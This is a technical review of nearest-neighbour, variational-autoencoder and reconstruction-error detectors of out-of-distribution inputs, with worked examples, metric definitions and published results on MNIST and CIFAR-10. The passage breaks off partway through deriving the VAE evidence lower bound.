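# Nearest-neighbour, variational autoencoder and reconstruction-error detectors of out-of-distribution inputs: costs and assumptions

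## Out-of-distribution detection and the three kinds of detector

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input resembles the data that a machine-learning model was trained on. Inputs from the same distribution as the training data are in-distribution, and a detector should flag any others as OOD. Anomaly, novelty and outlier detection are names for much the same task, and Mesarcik, Ranguelova and colleagues (2021) call the distinctions between these terms vague in *Improving Novelty Detection using the Reconstructions of Nearest Neighbours*.

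A detector usually gives each input a single score for how unusual it is. The score can be the input's distance to stored training examples, its likelihood under a probability model called a variational autoencoder, or the error a network makes when it compresses and then reconstructs the input. Denouden, Salay and colleagues briefly discuss all three in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2018) and identify a fault in each.

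### Why a deployed model needs a detector

A classifier must pick from a fixed list of labels, even when none of them fits the input. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and it assigned an average probability of 91% to the digit it chose. The same network erred on less than 2% of real digits. Part of the cause is the softmax function, which exponentiates the network's raw outputs and so turns small differences between them into large differences in probability. Confidence still tended to be lower on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, enough to serve as a baseline detector, but one could not tell from the 91% alone that the input was noise.

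*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) gives the examples of a self-driving car that meets an unexpected emergency scene and a food-sorting line with foreign material on it, possibly an allergen. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) covers cameras that find the runway during landing, and cites the European aviation safety agency among the authorities that stress the need for OOD monitoring. Systems that act on the world have a further difficulty, because each action changes what they observe next. In these systems, according to *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), the agent can respond to a flag by deferring, intervening or falling back on a safe controller.

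Dario and colleagues, following earlier work by Guerin and others, treat OOD status as at best a rough proxy for model error, because a network may generalise to some OOD inputs and fail on some in-distribution ones. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) trained radar-image classifiers on simulated images with heavy noise added, then tested them on simulated images without the noise. Their detector flagged between 48% and 92% of the clean images as OOD, depending on which of four trained networks it used, but classification accuracy stayed high, so many of the flags did not indicate errors.

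### Fit, score, threshold

In deployment the inputs form a mixture. Krumpl and colleagues write it as

$$P_{\text{test}}(x) = (1-\pi)\,P_{\text{ID}}(x) + \pi\,P_{\text{OOD}}(x),$$

where $\pi$ is the share of OOD inputs. Nobody knows $\pi$ in advance, and nobody knows $P_{\text{OOD}}$ either, which is why the standard procedure uses in-distribution data alone. First comes the fitting of a model to in-distribution data. The fitted model then supplies a score $s(x)$ for any input. Next, the user computes scores for in-distribution examples that took no part in the fitting, and picks a threshold $\lambda$ from them. From then on the detector flags $x$ whenever $s(x) > \lambda$. (Take a high score to mean an unusual input. Several papers flip the sign, which changes nothing of substance.)

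Setting the threshold on held-out examples matters because an autoencoder generally reproduces its training images a little better than new ones from the same source, so a threshold taken from training images is too tight. With nearest-neighbour distance, each training example is at distance zero from its own stored copy, which can produce a threshold of zero that flags practically everything. Rainey and colleagues avoid this by measuring each reference example against the others. They aimed to reject 1% of in-distribution images, and the rejection rate on newly generated ones was between 1.0% and 1.7%.

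The choice of threshold depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, describe the usual choice as a threshold that accepts a high fraction of in-distribution data, such as 95%. For one of their detectors, Mittag and colleagues use the largest score in the held-out data, so the detector flags only inputs more extreme than anything in that sample. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026) fits its detector on 400 episodes of a controller's behaviour and, in one of its two modes, sets the threshold at the median score of 100 separate episodes, which flags half of the ordinary inputs. That would be far too many where false alarms are disruptive, but it may be sensible where a false alarm only leads to some extra computation.

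The choice of calibration data also determines what counts as unusual. *RAPT* (2026), which covers humanoid robots trained in simulation and then run on real hardware, allows thresholds to be set from either simulated or real data. Thresholds from simulated data cause the detector to flag differences between simulation and reality. If the data come from the real robot instead, its sensor noise and sluggish actuators count as normal, and the detector flags only new events.

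Some published comparisons use out-of-distribution data for tuning. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, held out 1,000 images from each out-of-distribution dataset to tune two parameters of their method. Such data are rarely available for a deployed detector, so it is worth checking how each method was tuned before comparing results across papers.

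### The scores

An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The encoder $f$ compresses an input $x$ of $D$ numbers into a vector $z = f(x)$ of $m$ numbers, the latent code, and the decoder $g$ is trained to rebuild the input from that code. The narrowest layer, called the bottleneck, has width $m$. A handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels has $D = 784$, so a bottleneck of 16 leaves one number for every 49 pixels. The bottleneck is made narrow because, as Denouden and colleagues point out, a network with a bottleneck as wide as its input can learn to copy any input.

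*Reconstruction error* uses the autoencoder directly. The score is the mean squared difference between the input and the copy,

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{D}\,\lVert x - g(f(x)) \rVert^2 .$$

The hope is that a network which has practised only on in-distribution data will compress other things badly.

A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) turns the same architecture into a probability model. Its encoder produces a distribution over latent codes instead of a single code, and its decoder produces a distribution over inputs. In *Variational Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection using Reconstruction Probability*, An and Cho (2015) sample several codes for an input and average the probability that the decoder assigns to that input. They classify the input as an anomaly if the average is low.

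*Nearest-neighbour distance* needs only the latent vectors. The detector stores the vectors of all $n$ training examples in a feature bank, computes the vector $z$ of a new input, and takes as its score the distance to the $k$-th closest stored vector,

$$s(x) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert .$$

With $k = 1$ a single stray training example can make its whole surroundings look familiar. A larger $k$ demands more company.

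A fourth quantity, the Mahalanobis distance, comes up so often beside these that it needs a definition too. It replaces the feature bank with two summaries of the training vectors, their mean $\hat\mu$ and their covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$:

$$D_M(z) = \sqrt{(z-\hat\mu)^{\top}\,\hat\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\hat\mu)} .$$

In one dimension, the Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations between a point and the mean. In two dimensions, suppose the training vectors centre on the origin, with a standard deviation of 2 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and no correlation. The points (4, 0) and (0, 4) have the same Euclidean distance from the origin, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2 and 4, because the training data spread further along the first axis. The formula requires inverting $\hat\Sigma$, which can be numerically unstable, so people often add a small constant to the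 diagonal first. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* adds 0.01 in a latent space of 512 dimensions. Like several other papers, it also leaves out the square root, which does not affect the ranking of inputs.

### Two different latent spaces

"Latent space" means the space of vectors that a network computes internally, but the nearest-neighbour literature uses the term for two different things.

One place to search for an input's nearest neighbours is the bottleneck latent space of an autoencoder, which can be trained without labels. Mesarcik and colleagues and *ARES* (2022) both search there, then combine the neighbours with reconstruction. Mesarcik and colleagues compare the input with decoded copies of its neighbours. *ARES* keeps the latent codes and reconstruction errors of all training samples in memory, and compares the input's reconstruction error with the median error of its neighbours.

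The other space is the latent space of a classifier, normally the output of the last layer before the class decision. Sun and colleagues scale every vector to length one and then work in this space. Training the classifier requires labels and at least two classes, so this space can't be used when the in-distribution data are, for example, ten thousand photographs of one intact machine part.

Training a classifier favours features that separate its classes and gives no benefit for keeping the rest. An autoencoder has to keep whatever it needs to reconstruct the image, which may include the background and the lighting. Neither objective contains a term that pushes unfamiliar inputs away from familiar ones, so whether they end up far apart has to be tested separately in each space. The time and memory a search needs depend on the number and length of the vectors, regardless of which network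 produced them, so measurements of these carry over from one space to the other much more readily than measurements of accuracy do.

### AUROC and FPR95

The two most common metrics in the literature are AUROC and FPR95. AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged as the threshold varies. This area equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random in-distribution one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector misses when the threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. A lower FPR95 is better.

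Suppose six in-distribution inputs score 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8, and four OOD inputs score 6, 7, 9 and 10. The OOD inputs at 9 and 10 score higher than all six in-distribution inputs, and those at 6 and 7 score higher than five each. The OOD input therefore scores higher in 22 of the 24 possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of about 0.92. For FPR95, accepting at least 95% of six in-distribution inputs means accepting all six, so the threshold must be 8. This also accepts the OOD inputs at 6 and 7, so FPR95 is 50%.

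The same ten scores therefore look good on one metric and poor on the other because of a single in-distribution input. If that input scored 5.5 instead of 8, both metrics would be perfect. Real detectors show a milder version of this disagreement. In one experiment by Liang and colleagues, the baseline detector reached an AUROC of 95.3% but accepted 34.7% of the OOD images as in-distribution at the 95% setting.

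The meaning of FPR95, short for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", depends on which class counts as positive. Liang and colleagues count in-distribution inputs as positive, which gives the definition above. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) counts OOD inputs as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. On the toy list, catching all four OOD inputs means flagging everything from 6 upwards, including one of the six in-distribution inputs, which gives 17%, compared with 50% under the first definition. AUROC avoids this problem because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel show, swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the scores leaves it unchanged.

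Neither metric depends on how rare OOD inputs are, but in use their rarity strongly affects the share of alarms that are genuine. If one input in a thousand is OOD, a detector with an FPR95 of 50% will, among 100,000 inputs, catch 50 of the 100 OOD ones and also flag 4,995 ordinary ones, so about 1% of its alarms are genuine.

### The three claims of 2018

Denouden and colleagues criticise nearest-neighbour search for the computation it needs, the VAE for its assumptions, and reconstruction error for what it misses. They do not say, for example, what nearest-neighbour search assumes or what a VAE misses, so their criticisms do not rank the three detectors. Their claims are still definite enough to test.

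Denouden and colleagues report that Guo and colleagues (2018), in *An Anomaly Detection Framework Based on Autoencoder and Nearest Neighbor*, improved on reconstruction error alone by using nearest-neighbour distance in an autoencoder's latent space. Denouden and colleagues object that the method must go through the training set for each new input, and that the computation and memory this requires make it "impractical for many real-world applications". They give no timings or memory figures. Whether they are right depends on $n$, $m$, the search algorithm and the hardware, and at least the last two have changed since 2018.

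Denouden and colleagues write that the VAE of An and Cho, unlike nearest-neighbour search, can discard its training data once trained, but "requires making assumptions about the generating data distribution". The designer has to choose a prior over latent codes, commonly a normal distribution, and a family of distributions for the input given a code, such as a Gaussian for continuous data. The VAE does need these assumptions, but tests are needed to show how much harm a wrong choice does and whether the other two scores are as free of assumptions as the contrast implies. An and Cho compared their VAE with plain autoencoders and principal components analysis, and Denouden and colleagues added the contrast with nearest-neighbour search.

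Plain reconstruction error needs no labels and assumes little about how the data arose, but it is insufficient on its own. Denouden and colleagues found that autoencoders sometimes reproduce OOD inputs with less error than many in-distribution ones. Any threshold strict enough to catch such an OOD input also flags every in-distribution input with a larger error. They explain that these OOD inputs receive latent codes far from those of any training example, in places where the decoder still happens to work well. They therefore added the Mahalanobis distance of the code to the score.

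## Reconstruction error, and why distant inputs can be reconstructed well

Reconstruction error takes only ordinary autoencoder training. The encoder $f$ and decoder $g$ start with random weights, and gradient descent adjusts these to lower the average squared error over the training inputs,

$$\min_{f,\,g}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{D}\,\lVert x_i-g(f(x_i))\rVert^2 .$$

The threshold then comes from held-out inputs in the usual way, and scoring a new input takes one pass through the two networks. For agents that act in an environment, Mittag and colleagues list a single state, a transition between states and a window of a trajectory as possible inputs, so the method is not limited to images.

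The argument for using reconstruction error is that a code of $m$ numbers cannot record everything about an input of $D$ numbers, so the network has to rely on regularities that the training inputs share. On this argument, an input from a different distribution lacks those regularities, so the decoder cannot rebuild it from the code, and a large error marks an outlier.

Inputs unlike the training data do sometimes have a higher reconstruction error. *An Introduction to Autoencoders* (2022) trains a network on the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and then tests it on images that include a shoe. The shoe has the highest error, 0.062.

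The claim that the decoder cannot rebuild unfamiliar inputs is doubtful. The training objective above contains only training inputs, so lowering their errors does not keep the errors on other inputs high. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (CMS Collaboration, 2025) describes the problem using two regions of the input space, the one that the training data occupy and the one where the autoencoder achieves low error. If training went well, the second region covers the first, but nothing stops it from extending further. The paper calls this outlier reconstruction. For the simplest autoencoders, one can calculate the extent of the low-error region exactly, and it is unbounded.

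### Zero error at any distance

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the $m$ perpendicular directions along which a centred dataset varies most. These directions are the columns of a matrix $V$ with $D$ rows. Encoding an input $x$ means computing $z = V^{\top}x$, and decoding means computing $Vz$. Because the columns have length one and are perpendicular, $V^{\top}V$ is the identity matrix.

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, revisit a 1988 analysis by Bourlard and Kamp to find inputs that come back unchanged. Take any vector $c$ of $m$ numbers and form the input $x = Vc$. Its copy is

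$$VV^{\top}(Vc) = V(V^{\top}V)c = Vc = x ,$$

so its error is zero, whatever $c$ is. The inputs of this form fill a flat subspace that runs to infinity. To get far from all the training examples at once, start at the outer edge of their projections onto the subspace and move outwards. The distance to every projection then grows without limit. By Pythagoras, the distance to the example itself is at least as large.

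The proof also holds for an autoencoder with one linear encoder layer and one linear decoder layer. At the optimum, the encoder computes $CV^{\top}x$ for some invertible matrix $C$, and the decoder computes $VC^{-1}z$. $C^{-1}$ and $C$ cancel, so the reconstruction is again $VV^{\top}x$. Extra linear layers multiply out into a single one, and bias terms subtract the mean and add it back.

Bouman and Heskes also give a two-dimensional example in symbols, and here is a version with numbers. Suppose the training points lie on the diagonal between (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the code is one number. The best direction is $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. The training point (0.5, 0.5) gets the code 0.71 and decodes to (0.5, 0.5). The test point (100, 100) gets the code $200/\sqrt{2} \approx 141.4$, which decodes to $141.4/\sqrt{2} = 100$ in each coordinate. Its reconstruction error is zero, although the nearest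 training point is 140 units away.

The point (1, 0) is only 0.71 from the nearest training point. It also gets the code 0.71, so it decodes to (0.5, 0.5), with a mean squared error of 0.25. Any threshold between 0 and 0.25 flags this near point and passes the far one, because the error measures only how far an input lies from the line. The code gives the input's position along the line, and it ranges from 0 to 1.41 for the training points but is 141 for the far point.

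Real data scatter around the line, so ordinary inputs have some reconstruction error. The point (100, 100) lies exactly on the line and has none, so it would get the most normal score. Pixel values have fixed limits, so no photograph can lie a hundred times further out than the rest, but the subspace still passes through parts of the permitted range that contain no training images.

### What nonlinear networks change

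Most practical autoencoders use the ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. This makes the network piecewise linear, with a new piece wherever a unit switches on or off. Far enough out in a given direction, units stop switching and the network applies one fixed linear map, so the argument about PCA can apply there.

In the diagonal example, the training points and (100, 100) all have codes that are positive or zero, so applying a ReLU to the code leaves the error for (100, 100) at zero. The point (−100, −100) has a negative code, which the ReLU replaces with zero, so the decoder returns (0, 0) and the mean squared error is 10,000. A detector based on a ReLU network can therefore miss distant inputs on one side of the data while detecting those on the other.

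Bouman and Heskes trained small networks on synthetic points in the plane, 100 per cluster, and mapped the error over the surrounding area. With a single round cluster, a ReLU network's error was lower in a zone well outside the data than in much of the area the data occupied. Data along a parabola produced larger zones like this, including with a deeper network. These zones need not extend indefinitely, since the encoder and decoder may not match exactly that far from the data. With two clusters, some of the space between them also had low error. Bouman and Heskes suspect that the units responsible had barely changed from their random starting values.

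Sigmoid units flatten out for large positive and negative inputs, so the reconstruction stays bounded and distant points get large errors. The sigmoid network worked as intended on a single cluster. On two clusters, the error in a strip between them was lower than for many, though not all, normal points, because the sigmoids fitted to each cluster blend where they meet. Deep sigmoid networks are also hard to train because their gradients shrink from layer to layer, so switching to sigmoids helps mainly in small networks.

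### Constructed digits

To test whether the same problem occurs with images, Bouman and Heskes trained convolutional autoencoders on selected MNIST digits. They used a two-dimensional latent space, which was easy to plot and ruled out the explanation that the network had learned to copy every input. They decoded each point on a grid over this space into an artificial image, passed that image through the autoencoder and recorded the reconstruction error.

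With the digits 4, 5 and 7 as normal data, the grid search found a low-error area outside the training codes. An image decoded from it had an error of 0.014, while the lowest error for a normal digit was 8.47. The image shares some strokes with the training digits but looks like none of them. With the digits 0 and 1, a small area where the two classes meet produced a blend of the two shapes, with an error of 0.022, while the lowest normal error was 1.61. (Pixels run from 0 to 1, so a mean squared error could not reach 8.47. These figures are presumably sums over pixels, which does not affect the comparisons.) Another low-error area, at the edge of the ones, decoded to a slanted 1, which is a good digit and an example of the generalisation beyond the training data that a user wants.

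These results show that such images exist, but give little evidence of how often a detector would meet one. The search covered only images produced by the decoder itself, where low errors are easiest to find. A two-number code also reconstructs ordinary digits badly, so the normal errors used for comparison were high. The failure was erratic too. It was not always easy to find, depending on the random seed and the choice of digits, and in some runs a low-error area vanished in one epoch of training and came back in the next. Bouman and Heskes see this as a warning, because a user with only normal data cannot tell whether a trained network has the problem. They recommend searching every trained autoencoder for such images. A grid search is impractical for a code of 64 numbers, so they suggest gradient descent in that case.

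### One autoencoder per digit

Denouden and colleagues tested this problem on real images. They trained a separate autoencoder on each MNIST digit and treated the other nine digits as OOD. One network, trained on zeros with a 16-number code, reconstructed some other digits with less error than it did at least 48% of the test zeros, though a person would not have mistaken those digits for zeros.

Their explanation, that such images get codes far from the training codes, is the diagonal example in a curved form. Their hybrid score adds the Mahalanobis distance of the code to the reconstruction loss $\ell$, with each divided by its standard deviation on validation data so that neither dominates:

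$$s(x) = \frac{D_M(f(x))}{\sigma_M} + \frac{\ell(x)}{\sigma_\ell} .$$

Setting the two weights requires only in-distribution data. The experiment tested ten bottleneck widths for each of the ten digits. Before the split by digit, there were 50,000 MNIST images for training and 10,000 for validation. The networks had two convolutional layers on each side of the bottleneck. Training used binary cross-entropy instead of squared error because it converged faster and to a better result.

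The table gives FPR95 for the zeros, and the mean over all ten digits as calculated from the full results of Denouden and colleagues.

| Bottleneck width | Digit 0, error alone | Digit 0, hybrid score | Mean of ten digits, error alone | Mean of ten digits, hybrid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.240 | 0.070 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.040 | 0.035 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
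| 16 | 0.088 | 0.014 | 0.63 | 0.23 |
| 32 | 0.196 | 0.020 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| 64 | 0.281 | 0.020 | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| 128 | 0.764 | 0.095 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| 256 | 0.217 | 0.186 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| 512 | 0.967 | 0.842 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| 798 | 0.500 | 0.726 | 0.83 | 0.74 |

OOD inputs seem to be the positive class in these figures, because the precision-recall results published with them are consistent only with that choice. If so, when 95% of the other digits were detected at width 32, reconstruction error alone also flagged 19.6% of the zeros, while the hybrid score flagged 2.0%.

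The hybrid score had a lower FPR95 than error alone in 88 of the 100 combinations of digit and width. Ten of the twelve exceptions are for the digit 1, where error alone was already almost perfect. The worst exception is the digit 5 at width 2, where FPR95 rose from 0.272 to 0.656. Two numbers may be too few to give other digits distinctive codes, in which case the distance term mostly adds noise to an error score that already worked fairly well. At width 32, the hybrid score's FPR95 for the same digit was 0.202, lower than that of error alone at any width.

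The column for zeros shows that the width can be too small or too large. At width 2 the network underfits. It reconstructs even zeros, the digit it was trained on, badly, so their errors overlap with those of other digits. At width 8 it reconstructs zeros well but other digits badly. At larger widths it reconstructs the other digits better too, and the gap in error closes again. The jumps at the bottom of the column, from 0.764 to 0.217 and back up to 0.967, look like variation between training runs, but the paper reports only one result per setting.

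Adding the distance term moves the best code width from about 4 to about 64. A wide code makes reconstruction error less useful because the autoencoder reconstructs more outliers well, but it also gives the distance more directions in which an outlier can stand out. The hybrid score is also less sensitive to width, with means between 0.19 and 0.23 for widths from 16 to 64. This matters in practice because nobody can pick the best width for a given digit without OOD examples to test on.

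The hybrid score gets much worse when the bottleneck size exceeds 64, and the architecture may explain why. The encoder ends in two filters after two rounds of pooling. If each round halves the image's width and height, as the matching layers in the decoder suggest, only 7 × 7 × 2 = 98 numbers reach the bottleneck. The four widest settings then compress nothing further, and none of the networks could copy every possible image, even with a bottleneck of 798, which Denouden and colleagues describe as the size of the original input (MNIST images have 784 pixels). They could still copy other digits well enough to ruin the detector. If the bottleneck layer is linear, its codes also fill at most 98 dimensions, so the covariance matrix for a bottleneck of 256 or more has no proper inverse and the Mahalanobis distance becomes unreliable.

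The detector fails in a different way for the digit 8. With error alone, FPR95 was at least 0.998 at every width, so the detector would have had to flag almost every 8 to catch 95% of the other digits. The ones are the likely cause, because they make up about an eighth of the other digits and a single stroke is easy to reproduce. In *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, Yoon, Noh and Park (2021) instead trained on nine digits and held out the tenth as OOD. An ordinary autoencoder trained without ones scored an AUROC of 0.131 on them, so it usually reproduced them better than the digits it had trained on. With nines held out, the AUROC was 0.537, close to chance. Yoon and colleagues suggest that the network recombines parts it learned from the training digits, and point out that a 4 laid over a 7 looks much like a 9.

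Distance in the latent space will not catch every well-reconstructed outlier either. It should help with the image that Bouman and Heskes found outside the codes for 4, 5 and 7. It would probably miss their blend of 0 and 1, whose code lies between the two classes, roughly where the mean of all the codes would fall. Denouden and colleagues trained each network on a single digit, so their data could not contain an outlier between two normal classes. They left datasets with several normal classes and more natural images to future work.

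### From digits to photographs

Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020) tested the score on such data in *Likelihood Regret*. They trained a VAE on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. The AUROC was 0.279 on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, and 0.027 on MNIST digits, both far below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Xiao and colleagues label these results "latent Mahalanobis distance", but the formula in their appendix is the full hybrid score of Denouden and colleagues, with the same weighting. The only change is that it uses the mean of the VAE's distribution over codes in place of the code. The low figures are therefore evidence against the hybrid score as a whole and don't measure how well the distance works alone.

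The same score worked well in the other direction. For a VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing, AUROC ranged from 0.877 on MNIST digits to 1 on random noise. A VAE trained on house numbers separated them from CIFAR-10 photographs with an AUROC of 0.955, compared with 0.279 when the two datasets were swapped.

The two directions differ in which dataset is visually simpler. Reconstruction error alone has the same bias. When Yoon and colleagues trained a plain autoencoder on CIFAR-10, it scored 0.175 against house numbers, 0.006 against uniformly grey images and 1.0 against noise. A grey image has hardly any detail to lose, and a network that can reconstruct fur and foliage can also reconstruct a flat surface. In *READ*, Jiang, Ge and colleagues (2023) sorted OOD images by how far a lossless compression program could shrink them. Images simpler than CIFAR-10 tended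 to have lower errors than CIFAR-10, and images of similar complexity had similar errors. Only the more complex images had clearly larger errors, as the method assumes all OOD images will. Reconstruction error therefore measures, to a fair extent, how complex an image is.

The reason the distance term did not make up for this is less obvious. One mean and one covariance matrix had to describe ten classes of photograph, whereas in the MNIST experiment they described one digit. VAE training also pulls all codes towards a common prior, which may make outliers harder to separate by distance. Xiao and colleagues did not test the two terms separately, so their results do not establish the cause.

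### Training against reconstructed outliers

If the trouble is that training never penalises low error in the wrong places, an obvious remedy is to add a penalty. Yoon and colleagues do so by turning the reconstruction error into a probability density,

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{\Omega}\,e^{-\ell(x)/T}, \qquad \Omega = \int e^{-\ell(x')/T}\,dx' ,$$

where $T$ is a constant called the temperature. They call the model a normalised autoencoder. The density must add up to one over all possible inputs, so low error in one place has to be paid for with higher error elsewhere. Training maximises the likelihood of the training data, and the gradient of the quantity that it minimises has two parts:

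$$\frac{1}{T}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{data}}\big[\nabla \ell(x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p}\big[\nabla \ell(x')\big]\Big).$$

The left part lowers the error of training inputs, as in any autoencoder. The right part raises the error of inputs drawn from the model's own density, which the network currently reconstructs well. If the network can reconstruct some outlier, that outlier will eventually appear among the samples, and the next update will raise its error. In effect, training keeps repeating the search for such outliers that Bouman and Heskes carried out by hand.

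An ordinary linear autoencoder with a code at least as wide as the input copies every input. Under suitable conditions, the normalised version instead becomes a Gaussian distribution with the covariance of the training data. Its reconstruction error is then proportional to the squared Mahalanobis distance of the input, so it grows in every direction, including towards (100, 100).

The improvement on images was large. With the same network architecture, the mean AUROC over the ten held-out digits rose from 0.677 to 0.955, and the AUROC for the held-out digit 1 rose from 0.131 to 0.919. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, AUROC reached 0.920 against house numbers and 0.963 against grey images. Yoon and colleagues tuned their settings on an extra OOD dataset, separate from the test data, so the method used slightly more information than in-distribution data alone provides.

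The drawback is that each training step needs fresh samples, which the method produces with a Markov chain, a random walk that drifts towards inputs with low error. Yoon and colleagues first run a short chain in the latent space, decode where it ends, and start the main chain from there. This step is essential, because two standard ways of starting the chain gave mean AUROCs of 0.679 and 0.682 on the held-out digits, no real gain over the plain autoencoder. The appendix to *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* shows that results on the held-out nines were also sensitive to other choices. Restricting the codes to the surface of a sphere raised the AUROC from 0.662 to 0.957. Without prior training as an ordinary autoencoder, it was 0.552.

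The CMS Collaboration had further problems when it used normalised autoencoders to look for unusual particle jets. The loss is the difference between two average errors, one that training lowers and one that it raises, and such a loss can become numerically unstable. The collaboration also describes a way the method can still end up reconstructing outliers. Its own version minimises the Wasserstein distance between the training data and the model's samples, which is the smallest average distance that the points of one set must be moved to turn it into the other. The collaboration trained this version on simulated jets from known physics, and reports that training was stable and that the detector picked out many hypothetical dark-matter signals on which a standard autoencoder failed. In both versions the Markov chain runs only during training, so scoring an input takes no more computation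 than with a plain autoencoder.

### Cheaper repairs, and repairs that need more data

Narrowing the bottleneck requires no extra computation to train. Bouman and Heskes cite 2024 work by Cai and others for the claim that a narrow enough code prevents a network from copying everything. But the digits Bouman and Heskes constructed themselves came from a code of only two numbers, and in the experiment with one autoencoder per digit, the narrowest setting did not give the best average. A narrow bottleneck prevents wholesale copying, but the network can still reconstruct inputs that happen to lie on the surface the decoder can reach, and it reconstructs ordinary inputs less well.

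Denoising trains the network to recover clean inputs from corrupted ones. Yoon and colleagues found that it raised mean AUROC on held-out digits from 0.677 for the plain autoencoder to 0.731, but left AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, unchanged at 0.175. The corrupted inputs all lie close to the training data, so the network is not trained on distant inputs.

In 2019, Gong and others proposed a memory module that limits the decoder to codes assembled from stored normal patterns, so an unusual code never reaches the decoder. However, normal inputs that the stored patterns do not cover well also get large errors. Bouman and Heskes describe the loss of reconstruction quality as severe and the added training complexity as substantial. Yoon and colleagues could not find training code for the module, so they compared their method with a related model that also allows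 only a finite set of codes. The related model averaged 0.736 on the held-out digits.

Where labels exist, a classifier can help detect OOD inputs. Jiang and colleagues pass both the input and its reconstruction through a classifier and measure the reconstruction error between the two feature vectors instead of between pixels. They add the distance from the input's features to the nearest class. With CIFAR-10 as normal data and nine OOD datasets, the class distance alone averaged an AUROC of 90.2%, the reconstruction error alone 75.4%, and the two together 90.8%. The gain in AUROC is slight, but FPR95 fell from 46.3% to 37.6%, and to 33.3% when they halved the weight of the reconstruction error for inputs whose complexity was typical of CIFAR-10, to correct the bias towards simple images. The method needs a second trained network and labelled data, whereas reconstruction error alone works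 without labels.

*When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026) treats it as unsafe to assume that distant inputs will be reconstructed poorly. It lists compact and sparse codes, denoising, masked inputs and memory banks as existing ways to constrain reconstruction. It also proposes Nested Manifold Carving, which targets directions that lead away from the normal data but are still retained in the latent code.

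*Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) fits two flat subspaces, like those of PCA, to a network's features. One should reconstruct the features of normal data well and those of outliers badly, and the other should do the reverse. Training adds a penalty whenever either subspace reconstructs the other group's features too well. The doubtful assumption that outliers reconstruct badly thus becomes a training objective. But the method requires a collection of auxiliary outliers, and real OOD inputs may look nothing like them.

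## What a variational autoencoder assumes and the scores it yields

A variational autoencoder (VAE) adds to an ordinary autoencoder an account of how the inputs arise. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, describe this account as two random draws. The first picks a code $z$ from a prior distribution $p(z)$. The decoder turns $z$ into the parameters of a distribution $p(x\mid z)$, and the second draw picks the input $x$ from that distribution. The probability of an input under the whole model averages over every code that might have led to it:

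$$p(x)=\int p(x\mid z)\,p(z)\,dz .$$

A low $p(x)$ is supposed to mark an unusual input. When the decoder is a neural network, the integral that defines $p(x)$ cannot be computed exactly, so detectors use an approximation to it or part of such an approximation. This gives at least five different scores, which several papers have confused.

### What the user chooses

The prior is usually a standard normal distribution, with mean zero, variance one and no correlation between the numbers in the code. The model therefore assumes that the codes together form one round cloud around the origin, even if the data fall into ten separate classes. The data themselves need not be normally distributed, because $p(x)$ mixes infinitely many simple distributions, one per code, and the mixture can be very complicated (*An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, 2019).

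The decoder distribution depends on the type of data. An and Cho recommend a Gaussian for continuous data and a Bernoulli distribution for binary data, while Xiao and colleagues give each pixel a categorical distribution over its 256 possible values. All these versions treat the features as independent given the code, so they assume that whatever the code leaves out is separate noise in each pixel. This is rarely true of photographs, where neighbouring pixels of fur or grass vary together. The choice of distribution also affects how errors are penalised. A Gaussian penalises an error by its square, whereas a categorical distribution does not assume that brightness 127 is close to 128.

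The last choice is the family of distributions for the encoder. The encoder returns an approximation $q(z\mid x)$ to the true posterior $p(z\mid x)$, the distribution of codes given the input. The approximation is usually a Gaussian with a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for each number in the code, and no correlations between those numbers. This choice limits how accurately the model can estimate $p(x)$, but it is not an assumption about the data.

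### The evidence lower bound

The derivation needs the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\Vert\,p)=\mathbb{E}_q[\log q-\log p].$$

It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. By the definition of conditional probability, $p(x)=p(x,z)/p(z\mid x)$ for any code $z$. Take logarithms, add and subtract $\log q(z\mid x)$, and average over codes drawn from the encoder. The left side does not depend on $z$, so averaging leaves it alone:

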